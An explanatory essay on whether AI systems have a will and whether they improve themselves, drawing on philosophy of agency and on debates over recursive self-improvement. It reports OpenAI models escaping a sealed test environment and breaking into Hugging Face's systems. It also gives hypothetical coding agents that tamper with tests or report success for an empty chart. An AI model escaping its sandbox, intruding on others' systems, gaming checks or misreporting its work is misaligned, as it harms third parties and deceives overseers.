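# Whether AI has a will of its own, and what self-improving AI would require

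## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do work that otherwise requires human thought. Most of what people now call AI is built on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have turned these models into assistants that answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. Long before these systems existed, people asked whether a machine could have aims of its own, and whether it could make itself or its successors more capable.

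A common view is that today's AI does neither. On this view AI has no directed will, does not improve itself, and could not start to without an engineering breakthrough that has not happened. That is four claims in one sentence:

1. AI has no will of its own.
2. AI does not improve itself.
3. Before AI could improve itself, someone would have to make a breakthrough.
4. Nobody has made that breakthrough.

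The four questions call for different kinds of evidence. The first is partly about what a will is, the second is about what existing systems do, and the third is a forecast about engineering. The fourth makes sense only once somebody has specified what the breakthrough would be. The questions are also largely independent of one another. For example, an AI with no will might still improve itself if its users gave it that job.

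The first two claims have recent defenders. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped their sealed environment during an internal security test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. Days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "we are now, like, in the singularity", meaning the point at which machines surpass human intelligence and improve themselves too fast for people to predict or control. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter disagreed in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). They argue that today's systems act on goals people give them, and that a model cannot make itself smarter because that takes another training run, with new data that people have curated and tens of thousands of specialist chips. The National's editorial *No, AI does not have 'free will'* (2026) attributed the models' behaviour in the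 break-in to human design.

Positions on the third claim are less clearly divided. In *The Myth of Recursive AI Self-Improvement*, Pickering (2026) accepts that models now generate training data, write code and evaluate outputs for later models, but denies that this is, or will become, autonomous self-improvement. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark think AI could build its own successors sooner than most institutions expect, but they concede in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) that more computing power and data might never produce good research judgment, in which case further progress would need a new idea. The full statement, which combines all four claims, is best treated as a common view rather than attributed to any one author.

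### Will, goals and self-change

"Directed will" is a lay phrase with no settled technical meaning. *Will* here means the capacity to set or endorse one's own ends and to act on them. *Goal-directedness* is a weaker condition. A system is goal-directed to the degree that its tendency to bring about some outcome explains its behaviour, regardless of who supplied the goal. *Agency* is the capacity to act on an environment in pursuit of goals, and accounts differ on whether an agent must also have a self, a body or its own norms.

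*Self-modification* is any change a system makes to itself, for better or worse. *Self-improvement* is self-modification that raises the system's performance by some measure. It therefore requires an *evaluator* to determine whether the new version performs better than the old one. The evaluator may be a test suite, a proof checker, another model or a person.

Ordinary machines can have some of these properties without the others. A thermostat has a target. It switches the heating on when the room falls below 20 degrees and compensates when someone opens a window. Someone else set that temperature, and the thermostat never alters its own wiring. Some computer worms rewrite their own code every time they copy themselves, which helps them evade antivirus software that looks for a known pattern, but the thousandth copy is no better at spreading than the first. A chess program pursues a win through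 positions its programmers never imagined, but the programmers chose winning as its goal. Conversely, a person can exercise a will without improving at anything, for example by deciding to retire and then retiring.

The Hugging Face break-in shows why these distinctions matter. It is decent evidence of goal-directedness, since the models found their own route to a result. It is poor evidence of will, because they were pursuing a good score on a test that OpenAI had set. It is no evidence of self-improvement because, as the University of Sydney pair point out, the model was the same afterwards as before.

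### How developers build and run an AI agent

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very long formula containing billions of adjustable numbers called *weights*. Developers set the weights in stages. In *pretraining*, software feeds the network a stretch of text, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The software then calculates a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the one that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 when *p* is 50% and about 4.6 when *p* is 1%. The software adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats this process over an enormous body of text. The resulting model continues text well, including arguments, instructions and computer code.

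*Reinforcement learning* comes next. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the version behind many recent gains in coding and mathematics. Developers choose the problems and the checks that a program runs on the model's answers. When an attempt succeeds, training adjusts the model to produce more text like it. Successful text tends to be longer and includes phrases that lead the model to restate a problem from another angle. Because this stage rewards whatever reaches the checkable result, it is a likely source of the persistence that users notice in AI agents.

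The developer then freezes the weights and releases the model, so nothing a user types in ordinary use changes the weights. Freezing is a design choice that may not last. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) that Google was looking into models that keep learning after training, while people use them.

A frozen model only takes in text and returns more text. To make an *agent* out of it, developers wrap it in a *scaffold*, ordinary software that supplies tools, memory and a loop. On each turn, the scaffold sends the model the goal, any standing instructions and a record of the work so far. The model's reply may contain a request to use a tool, such as a command to run a program. The scaffold carries out the request, adds the result to the record and sends everything back. Riemer and Peter emphasize that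 the goal is stored outside the model and has to be supplied again on every cycle. That is true of the goal a user types, but it is disputed whether training also leaves tendencies in the weights that work as goals.

Suppose a user tells a coding agent that the export button in a web application does nothing. The scaffold loads an instruction file, which contains notes on how to work with the application, and passes it to the model with the complaint. The model replies with a command to search the code for the button. The search finds a call to a function that someone has since renamed. The model's next reply corrects the name and gives a command to run the tests, which fail because the test database is off. The model then issues a command to start the database, and the tests pass. Before finishing, the agent adds a line to its instruction file saying to start the test database first. The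 scaffold will load that line next time, so the agent can avoid the failed run.

| Part | What the job did to it | Does the change last? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Nothing | No change to last |
| Scaffold (loop and tools) | Nothing | No change to last |
| Record of the session | Grew with every command and result | Not in the next session, which starts with a fresh record |
| Instruction file | Gained a line | Yes, until someone deletes the line |
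| Web application | Lost a bug | Yes, though the application is not part of the agent |

Whether the agent modified itself depends on what the "self" in self-improvement is, a question Salvaggio raises. If the agent is only the weights, it did not modify itself. If the agent also includes the scaffold and the files it loads, it did, and if the new line saves time on the next job, it also improved itself as measured by time. A wrong line would have made the agent worse, and nothing in this simple loop would have caught the mistake.

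*Recursive* self-improvement (RSI) is narrower still. The Alignment Forum's *Recursive Self-Improvement*, an entry in a reference work on AI safety, reserves the term for improvements to the ability to make improvements. An agent's note about a database does not qualify, but a note telling the agent to check after every job whether its older notes still hold might, in a very small way.

Riemer and Peter acknowledge that models help to improve the parts around them by tuning prompts, generating training data and writing scaffold code. They reply that each of these gains still belongs to a loop that people started. This is a fair point about who starts the process and to what end, so it supports the claim about will better than the claim that AI does not improve itself.

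### Good's argument

The classic argument that machine self-improvement could run away from people is the work of I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked alongside Alan Turing. It appeared in 1965 and has three steps:

1. Suppose that someone builds an "ultraintelligent machine", one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design machines better than itself.
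3. The better machines could do the same in their turn. An "intelligence explosion" follows, and human intelligence falls far behind.

Good gave the third step in a single clause and called the outcome unquestionable.

Good does not mention a will in his argument. The machine designs other machines because it can, and his premises allow that its owners asked it to. No machine has to rewrite itself either, since each one builds a successor, and the "self" that improves is a series of machines. Good did worry about control. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quotes the passage at length, including Good's remark that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good also expected the machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", according to the abstract of Good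 (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*.

Good also wrongly thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century. His argument is conditional, so the missed date does not refute it. Its weakness is the word "unquestionably", because the third step works only if each gain in intelligence brings a large enough gain in the ability to design the next machine. The philosopher David Chalmers stated this premise explicitly in 2010 and called it the "proportionality thesis", as Cunningham (2026) records in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a collection of such passages with their dates. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) dispute Good's inference in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, arguing that if ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out, machines could design better machines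 without any explosion.

Good assumed more than the argument needs. A machine that surpassed people only at AI research, and remained mediocre at law or poetry, would be enough for the second step. Most of the current debate is about this narrower kind of machine.

### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, popularised the phrase in the 2000s, using it for a hypothetical "seed AI", a program built to understand and modify itself. Its meaning has since changed considerably. Two researchers at METR, an organisation that assesses the capabilities and risks of AI systems, report that everyone who uses the phrase means some feedback from what models can do to how models improve. People disagree about how much feedback is required.

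In the loosest sense, AI is self-improving if it contributes in any way to its own improvement. METR's researchers attribute this meaning to Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk. Cunningham and colleagues object that it would cover almost any technology since the dawn of humanity. For example, engineers design new computer chips on computers that run on older ones.

Favaro and Clark define RSI much more strictly, as an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Making engineers faster does not count, however large the speed-up, if people still choose the direction. In a June 2026 newsletter, which Cunningham also quotes, Clark called this definition the "maximalist" version and described a "prosaic" one, a compounding speed-up in the AI companies' productivity.

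Cunningham and colleagues drop the term for technical purposes and instead define *self-sustaining acceleration*, which is AI progress that keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute (the computing power used to train models). It doesn't require full automation, because a fixed number of people could direct increasingly productive machines. Even fully automated research could slow down if each discovery is harder than the last.

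Whether RSI has begun therefore depends on which of these a speaker has in mind, and one piece of evidence shows how far the answers diverge. METR spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining AI research at Anthropic. As Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the speed-up to help from AI. These figures are uncertain, since the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

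Even if we take the estimate at face value, whether RSI is under way depends on what the term means. In the loosest sense it plainly is, and it was before anyone had built a language model. In Favaro and Clark's sense it has not begun, because Anthropic's staff still set the goals. Favaro and Clark wrote in June that "we are not there yet". Self-sustaining acceleration remains unproven, since a pace can double once and then stay where it is. In September, Cunningham and colleagues calculated, very roughly, that the feedback was strengthening but still too weak to sustain itself.

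Commentators on METR's findings divide in much the same way. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold its own safety policy calls dramatic acceleration. That threshold requires a doubled pace plausibly attributable to AI, but not full automation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the doubling but says "full RSI" is still to come, perhaps in less than a year on a naive extrapolation.

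## The case that AI has no will of its own

The pace of AI research has little bearing on whether AI has a will. A company could double the pace of its research with tools that want nothing. People who deny that AI has a will have at least four independent arguments. Some point out that people supply a machine's goals. Some hold that only a system organised like an organism can have goals of its own. Some doubt that a machine can care which of its desires it acts on, and others doubt that a program trained to predict text has any goals.

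### Goals that come from outside

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter make the argument from origin informally when they remark that today's systems act on goals people give them. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that this is true in principle. A programmer, designer or data scientist always supplies an algorithm's objective, data and computing environment, so the algorithm can act only on somebody's behalf. Jaeger anticipates the objection that nobody writes a language model's aims into it line by line. He replies that the coding is indirect, but someone still built the model to find correlations in enormous datasets and complete phrases with them, and the model cannot decide to do something else.

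The argument would also rule out a human will, because nobody chooses the goals they start with. Evolution gave people hunger and the fear of falling, and parents and schools added much of the rest. List (2025) observes in *Can AI systems have free will?* that if free will required control over everything that shaped one's personality, preferences and beliefs, no human being would have it. A judge in a breach-of-contract case does not ask whether the defendant controlled the whole process that formed their character.

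A defender might answer that evolution had no purposes, whereas developers choose a model's goals to serve their own. But many human goals are also instilled on purpose. Suppose two violinists raise their daughter to love the violin, and at thirty she practises for hours a day because she does love it. Her parents planned this, but it would be odd to say that the love is theirs rather than hers.

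So the argument can't rely on a goal's origin alone. It needs a further condition to distinguish goals that a system has made its own from goals that someone merely installed. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde suggest one in passing in *Defining Agency* (2009). Social norms start outside the individual, they note, but the individual internalises them, acts on them and succeeds or fails by them, and that success or failure affects the individual. This last condition rules out a thermostat, since nothing happens to a thermostat if the room stays cold.

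A related objection is that AI shows no initiative, since a chatbot does nothing until someone types. List replies that such a system's agency may be dormant between prompts, like a hibernating animal's, and gives the example of a military drone that watches a coastline for a long time and responds to threats nobody defined in advance. This seems to answer the objection, because a sentry who stands still until ordered to move has a will the whole time. But the sentry's will doesn't come from standing still or moving, so the reply gives no positive reason to think the drone has a will.

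### What organisms have and language models lack

Biology offers one way to fill the gap. Barandiaran and colleagues reviewed definitions of agency from robotics, software and philosophy. They found a shared idea that an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to goals or norms, within some environment. From this they derived three conditions, which they consider jointly necessary and sufficient for agency.

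*Individuality* means that the system marks itself off from its surroundings. A bacterium does this because its metabolism makes the molecules of its membrane, and the membrane keeps the metabolism going. A table, a lamp, a pen and a computer form a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them, and a robot is often a unit in the same sense. If every unit needed an observer to pick it out, the observer, also a unit, would need another observer, and the explanation would never end.

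*Interactional asymmetry* means that the system is a source of activity and does not merely undergo what happens to it. "Source" turns out to be hard to define. Energy is a poor guide, because a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Statistical influence is no better, because a person who dives off a cliff and a person who falls off it move in much the same way except for a split second at the start. The proposed solution is to ask whether the system changes the terms of the interaction. With *S* for the state of the system and *E* for the state of its environment, it looks like this:

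- d*S*/d*t* = *F*<sub>Q</sub>(*S*, *E*)
- d*E*/d*t* = *G*<sub>Q</sub>(*S*, *E*)
- Δ*p* = *H*<sub>T</sub>(*S*), where *p* is part of *Q*

The equations for *S* and *E* are symmetrical because each changes in a way that depends on both. *Q* stands for the constraints on how they affect each other, such as solid ground underfoot. The expression for Δ*p* breaks the symmetry because, over some interval *T*, the system's own state changes some of those constraints. The diver's muscles cause the change from solid ground to free fall, while the person who slips undergoes the same change without causing it.

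*Normativity* means that the system has a standard of its own that it can meet or miss. The tremors of Parkinson's disease originate in the patient's body, but they are not actions, because there is no standard for them to meet. Planets have no such standard either, since they cannot fail to follow the law of gravity. A bacterium that keeps failing to find sugar dies, so sugar is good for it whether or not anyone is watching.

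*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) later applied the same conditions to ChatGPT. Its verdict is in the last row below, and the other rows come from Barandiaran and colleagues.

| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Own norms | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | No |
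| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT | No | In part | No | No |

Barandiaran and Almendros find it hard even to say what the individual would be. It might be the text going in, the mathematical operations that transform it, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever program it runs. None of these produces or maintains itself. A bare model also lacks asymmetry, because it responds to a prompt much as a ball rolls downhill. A scaffold that feeds the model's output back into it comes closer, as if the ball reshaped part of the slope as it rolled.

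On norms, they argue that developers choose the error measure that training reduces, and that the model has nothing at stake when it gets something wrong. They add that a model can find its own mistakes only when someone asks it to. That claim is out of date. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), an interview with the computer scientist of that name, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes models that stop partway through a mathematics problem, write that the approach is wrong and start again. Their main point still holds, though, because a model can catch an error by some standard without having set that standard.

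Jaeger argues that a bigger model would be no closer to agency, because agency depends on organisation rather than size. In a living cell, enzymes read the genes and the genes specify the enzymes, so each helps produce the other. Computer engineers instead keep software as separate from hardware as they can, so that one machine can run any program. Jaeger therefore considers the chance that a language model will ever achieve agency almost infinitesimally small. He concedes that programmers have long been able to emulate self-producing processes in software, but he thinks any such simulation must leave something out. He cites mathematical arguments for this but does not present them.

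Barandiaran and colleagues regard life as sufficient for agency but not necessary, and Tomczyk notes in *I Act Therefore I Live?* (2025) that none of their conditions mentions it. So although today's language models fail the conditions, it does not follow that every possible machine would. Meeting the conditions also cannot be enough for a will, because a bacterium meets all three and hardly anyone supposes that it endorses its ends.

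It is harder to say whether they are necessary. A hunger striker acts against the body's most basic norm for a political cause, which is a clear exercise of will. Barandiaran and Almendros answer that people also maintain a psychological identity, a network of habits, interests and plans with its own norms. The hunger striker preserves that identity even though doing so harms the body. This is a good answer, but it replaces metabolism with a different criterion, which is whether a set of tendencies keeps itself going through its own activity. Frozen weights do not meet this criterion, but an agent might meet it to a small degree if it kept rewriting its standing instructions and those instructions shaped each rewrite.

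A hypothetical AI agent that had to earn the money for its own servers, and would stop for good if it could not pay, would have something to lose. It would partly meet the biological account's requirement of precariousness. But if the same agent had no will when its servers were free, it is hard to believe that having to pay for them would be enough to give it one. The biological account is a serious theory of how things come to matter to an organism, but it gives weaker support to the claim that nothing else could have ends of its own.

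### Caring which desire wins

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt looked for the missing condition in the structure of a person's desires. Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, asks what distinguishes persons from other creatures, and does not answer that it is reason. Pomona College's course notes on the paper lay out its vocabulary:

- A *first-order desire* is a desire to do something.
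- A person's *will* is the first-order desire that actually moves them to act.
- A *second-order desire* is a desire to have a certain first-order desire.
- A *second-order volition* is a desire that a certain first-order desire be one's will.

Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to know what their craving feels like. The doctor wants to crave the drug but does not want the craving to lead to taking it. This is a second-order desire without a second-order volition, and for Frankfurt only second-order volitions make someone a person.

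Frankfurt calls a creature with first-order desires but no second-order volitions a *wanton*. Animals, small children and some adults are wantons. A wanton can reason and have conflicting desires, but in Frankfurt's words, "he does not care about his will" (quoted in Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*).

Frankfurt illustrates this with three addicts who all crave a drug and take it. The unwilling addict hates the craving and struggles against it, and can truthfully say that the force behind the act is not his own. The wanton addict has never considered whether he wants to be moved by the craving. If he also wants to save his money, he has no preference about which desire he ends up acting on. The willing addict is delighted with his condition. His will is not free, because he would crave the drug whatever he thought of the craving, but Frankfurt says that he takes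 it of his own free will.

The argument from origin lacked an account of what makes a goal one's own, and the example of the willing addict provides one. Chemistry produced his craving, but the craving is still his because he endorses it. On this theory, a goal becomes someone's own when they endorse it, wherever it came from.

Applied to AI, the argument is that even a very capable agent is at best a wanton. It might have first-order desires. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers language agents that store their plans as English sentences, which help cause their actions, and concludes that these agents would have beliefs and desires according to a wide range of theories. On some other theories they would not, because those theories tie desire to how human minds work internally. But even an agent with desires would be a wanton unless it cared which of them it acted on.

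A chatbot's statement that it endorses its values is poor evidence that it cares about them. People have written many sentences of that kind, and a model trained on them can produce more. Developers can also train a model directly to make such statements.

Constitutional AI, a training method that Barandiaran and Almendros describe, comes closer. Developers prompt a model to criticise and revise its own answers using a list of written principles, then train it on the revisions. The model's judgment of its own behaviour therefore changes how it behaves later. But it judges answers rather than desires, and the developers decide that its judgments will have this effect. A smoker who signs up at a clinic also leaves much of the work to others, but the smoker's own wish to be rid of the craving started the process.

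If Frankfurt is right, a machine would have to meet at least three conditions to endorse an aim. It would need to represent the aim as one of its own, as opposed to the task it has been given, and evaluate it. That evaluation would also have to help determine which aim governed its behaviour, reliably enough to hold when the wording or task changed.

Suppose a coding agent can pass its tests either by fixing the program or by tampering with the tests. If it has a rule against tampering and follows it, a strong desire may simply have beaten a weak one, which happens in wantons all the time. The agent would give better evidence of a will if, without being asked, it edited its own standing instructions to add a safeguard against its tendency to tamper, and accepted that this would slow its work. That would resemble an unwilling addict throwing away the drugs. Even then, the agent might only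 be imitating stories about people who do this, so researchers would also want evidence from inside the network.

However, Frankfurt's theory itself offers a good reply to this argument. Its conditions describe how desires relate to one another and don't mention biology. A machine that can have first-order desires has no obvious barrier to having desires about them. Suppose developers train an assistant to be helpful and to approve of its own helpfulness. If both dispositions are real and connected in the right way, the assistant is in roughly the willing addict's position, and Frankfurt's theory implies that it acts of its own free will.

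Many people will find that too easy, because the developers installed the approval along with the desire. Pomona College's notes raise the same worry about people whose upbringing brought their desires into line. The notes also raise the question of why the theory stops at the second order. If a second-order volition needs no further backing to count as one's own, it is unclear why a first-order desire should. If it does need backing, the chain never ends. A critic who denies the assistant a will must therefore also appeal to how its volitions arose, which brings back the argument from origin and its difficulty.

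Frankfurt's argument still bears most directly on will, as opposed to life or intelligence. It supports the modest conclusion that a fluent statement of endorsement is not good evidence that an AI system has second-order volitions. Better evidence would have to show those volitions affecting what the system does. The argument does not support the conclusion that no AI system could have them.

### Prediction, role-play and reward

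Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning and won the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, raises a more basic objection. He thinks language models have no goals to endorse. When Patel suggests in their interview that a model's goal is to predict the next word, Sutton answers that this is not a goal because "it doesn't change the world". The model's prediction has no effect on the text it is trying to predict. Sutton adds that without a goal, there is no right thing to say. He also argues that events can't surprise the model in his sense of the word, because it doesn't adjust what it has learned when a user replies unexpectedly.

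The mathematics of training supports this argument to some extent. Pretraining lowers the penalty −log *p* on text that people have already written, and that text stays the same however good the model is. Reinforcement learning instead raises the expected reward, E[*R*(*τ*)], where *τ* is a whole attempt at a task. The model's own output helps determine which attempts occur, so changing its weights also changes the attempts.

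Sutton's notion of a goal is fairly minimal, though. He uses the definition of intelligence given by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. A commenter on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues for reading the definition broadly, so that the goals need not be the agent's own: "An intelligent servant is quite conceivable". Sutton likewise calls the reward function arbitrary. For a chess player it is winning, and for a squirrel it may be getting nuts. His argument is about goal-directedness, and a machine could fully meet his requirement without having any will.

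Another view is that the goals that appear in a chatbot's behaviour belong to a character the model is playing, not to the model itself. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) distinguish the *simulator*, which is the model together with the software that draws text from it, from the *simulacra*, the characters it can produce. A character may seem to have beliefs and aims, but the simulator does not have them, much as an actor playing Hamlet has no murdered father to avenge. A dialogue agent acts, they write, but "it doesn't act *for itself*". The same network can play a pacifist in one conversation and a general in the next, so we can't infer much about the network from either character's aims.

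Shanahan and his co-authors see a limit to this argument. Once a character can send email or use other tools on the web, the difference between pretending to act for oneself and really doing so starts to look "a little moot". That is surely right about safety, since a role-played theft does the same harm as a real one. It is less clearly right about will, because the harm doesn't settle whose aims were behind the theft.

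The best reply to Sutton and the role-play view is that developers now train models by reward as well as by prediction, including on tasks that take many steps. Barandiaran and Almendros describe two ways to do this. In one, a separate model, trained on reasoning that people have marked step by step, scores each step of an answer. In the other, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model, training compares several complete attempts at a problem and rewards the better ones.

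Sutton himself concedes to Patel that in mathematics the models "can have a goal to find the proof". He limits this to mathematics because, he argues, a proof takes only computation, while the consequences of acting in the world have to be learned. But a coding agent in training runs its program and sees whether it works, so the concession is hard to limit to mathematics. Training with reward also weakens the role-play view, because it favours whatever gets the result, and convincing acting matters only so far as it helps. If a tendency to pursue results persisted through every character that a prompt could set up, it would make sense to attribute that tendency to the network. Researchers can measure whether trained models have such tendencies.

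Developers still choose the reward and freeze the weights before release, so Sutton's complaint that the models do not learn on the job still applies. Knowing that a model was trained with rewards also doesn't tell us whether it learned a goal that it represents and plans towards, or only many habits that happened to be rewarded. Even a model that does pursue a goal may not care whether it has that goal, in which case it fails the same condition as Frankfurt's wanton.

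Sutton's position gives little support to the view that machines cannot have aims. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that he puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence and has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. If Oak Lab succeeds, its agents will have goals in the sense that he says language models do not, though someone will still have decided what to reward.

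## The case that AI has goals and a will in a functional sense

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett attributed beliefs and desires to systems on the basis of their behaviour, whereas people who deny that AI has a will mostly look at the origin of its goals, the organisation of its parts or its attitude to its own desires. For Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as having them predicts what it does in ways that simpler descriptions miss. Beliefs and desires in this *functional* sense are whatever plays their role in explaining behaviour, whether the system runs on neurons or silicon. Some philosophers now extend this approach to free will.

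### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting a system, which *Interrogating artificial agency* illustrates with a thermostat. An observer who takes the *physical stance* applies the laws of physics to the parts to work out when the circuit will close. An observer who takes the *design stance* ignores the physics and assumes the device will do what its makers built it to do. An observer who takes the *intentional stance* treats the system as a rational agent. *A Principle of Intentionality* quotes Dennett's method for this stance, in which the observer works out which beliefs and desires the system ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will do what it ought to do in light of them.

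Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to add a chart to a web page. The agent chooses a charting library and gives a command to download it, but the company's firewall blocks the download. We can't use the physical stance to predict what happens next, because nobody could trace the currents through all the chips involved. Using the design stance, we can predict that the scaffold will add the error message to the record and send it to the model, and that the model will return some text, but not which text.

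An observer taking the intentional stance would say that the agent wants a working chart and believes the download is blocked, and would predict that it will look for another way. It may search the machine for an existing copy of the library or draw the chart with the browser's own tools. The observer can't be sure which, but can be fairly confident that the agent will try something like this and produce a chart.

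A simple script that lists a backup server would also get past this firewall. But it would stop at the first obstacle its author had not foreseen, as anyone could predict by reading it. With the agent, one short statement about what it wants lets us predict how it will respond to many obstacles that nobody listed. We can also predict from that statement that the agent will abandon the search if it learns that the client has cancelled the page.

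These predictions can be wrong. If the agent put an empty box on the page and reported success, the observer would have to attribute a different desire to it, such as getting the developer to accept the work, or stop looking for a stable one.

Experiments can therefore provide evidence against a particular desire. Language models state preferences when researchers ask them to choose between pairs of outcomes, and some people have taken these preferences as signs of a human-like value system. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* describes an experiment in which models could help bring about their preferred outcomes by writing better answers. The quality of the answers changed when the prompt urged more effort, assigned a role or hinted at harm. It didn't change when better answers would have led to a preferred outcome, so the stated preferences were not working as desires. This result isn't evidence against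 goals that an observer attributes to an agent based on its behavior, such as the wish for a working chart.

### From text prediction to desire

Even if a coding agent works by predicting the next word, it may also be correct to say that it has goals. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) argues that "it predicts words" is already a higher-level description than "it multiplies numbers". Anyone who finds the first description more illuminating accepts that higher-level descriptions can be useful, and needs a reason to stop at that one. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, makes a similar point using the work of the vision scientist David Marr, who described information-processing systems by their purpose, their procedure and their physical make-up. These descriptions can all be true at once, just as a complete account of someone's neurons would not make it false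 that they went to the shop because they wanted milk.

Shevlin also responds to the view that a chatbot's aims belong only to a character. When an actor plays a furious king, the actor's real intention to portray fury explains how the king behaves. If nothing behind a chatbot's character has any aims, it is unclear why attributing aims to the character predicts the chatbot's behaviour so well. One possible explanation is that the model combines patterns from human writing. Shevlin finds this plausible for early models, whose output resembled a picture drawn by several people who each saw only a fragment of it. He finds it less plausible for assistants that keep a steady personality, take in new information and work with other agents.

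This argument is good evidence that something stable guides the behaviour, but weaker evidence that it is a desire, because a large set of trained habits could also be stable. Shevlin distinguishes "shallow" mental concepts, such as belief and desire, which depend little on a system's internal workings, from "deep" ones, such as nausea, which depend on particular bodily processes. He suggests that language models may have something like beliefs and desires but nothing like nausea.

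The general position is *interpretationism*, on which a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, apply it to a puzzle about meaning. A language model can introduce a new name for a new thing, and no earlier author could have given that name its meaning. This is hard to explain if a model is like a photocopier, and everything it prints gets its meaning from what people wrote. If the model has intentions, the puzzle has a simple solution. Lederman and Mahowald stress that such intentions would not require consciousness, or even intelligence.

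Behaviour alone will not satisfy philosophers who think a desire must be a real state inside the system. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, therefore investigate both whether language models have internal representations and whether they have dispositions to act. List cites research that found representations of space and time inside language models, including individual artificial neurons that track where a place is or when something happened. Such findings support attributing beliefs to the models, but they don't by themselves support attributing desires, because a system can represent the world without having goals.

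### Agency in degrees

Much of the disagreement about whether AI systems are agents comes from treating agency as one property that a thing has or lacks. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung divides agency into five dimensions, so one system can rank above another on planning but below it on autonomy. He applies the dimensions to animals, game-playing programs, robots and language models, though he mostly discusses language models without tools. The last column of the table extends his dimensions to a present-day coding agent.

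| Dimension | What it covers | Language model without tools | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking certain states and restoring them after a disturbance | Minimal | Clear: it works around obstacles |
| Autonomy | Starting to act without a prompt, and learning instead of relying on built-in knowledge | None | Partial: it needs an instruction, then works alone |
| Efficacy | Changing the world without a person in between | None | High on a computer, low elsewhere |
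| Planning | Choosing steps for the sake of later ones | Limited | Substantial: it carries out long tasks |
| Intentionality | Acting for reasons it can reflect on and endorse | Open | Open |

Dung's minimal goal-directedness is easy to achieve. Bacteria have it because they reliably avoid harmful substances, but a pocket calculator does not because it never seeks anything out. Dung thinks accurate text prediction counts as a language model's goal, because he asks only whether attributing the goal helps to predict the system's behavior. Richard Sutton disagrees because he also requires a goal to involve changing the world.

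A higher degree of goal-directedness requires what psychologists call *goal-directed control*. A system with this kind of control represents how valuable each outcome is and how likely each action is to produce it. It then picks the action *a* with the highest expected value:

∑<sub>*o*</sub> P(*o* | *a*) · V(*o*)

Here *o* ranges over the possible outcomes, P is probability and V is value. An agent that acts from habit stores only a learned value for each action and repeats what has worked before.

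Psychologists use *outcome devaluation* experiments to separate goal-directed action from habit. They train a rat to press a lever for food, then, away from the lever, make the food unpleasant to the rat. If the rat presses less when it returns, it was acting on the value of the food, whereas continued pressing suggests habit. A rough equivalent for the coding agent is to let it discover halfway through the job that nobody wants the chart any more, from a file it opens for another reason. If the agent carries on anyway, it was probably following a routine.

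Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, while systems trained by supervised learning, which learn to match correct examples, are not. Both kinds learn to respond selectively to inputs, but only reinforcement learning is sensitive to *instrumental value*, the value an output has because of what it makes possible later.

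Reading an error log, for example, does not itself fix a bug. Suppose a coding model in training succeeds in 60% of attempts when it reads the log first and 20% when it does not. If a success earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0, the average reward is 0.6 with the log and 0.2 without it, so training will favour reading the log even though that step earns no reward of its own. Supervised learning would favour reading the log only if the training examples included it.

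By Butlin's criterion, a language model that has only been pretrained is not an agent, but there is a good case that one later trained on long tasks with reinforcement learning is.
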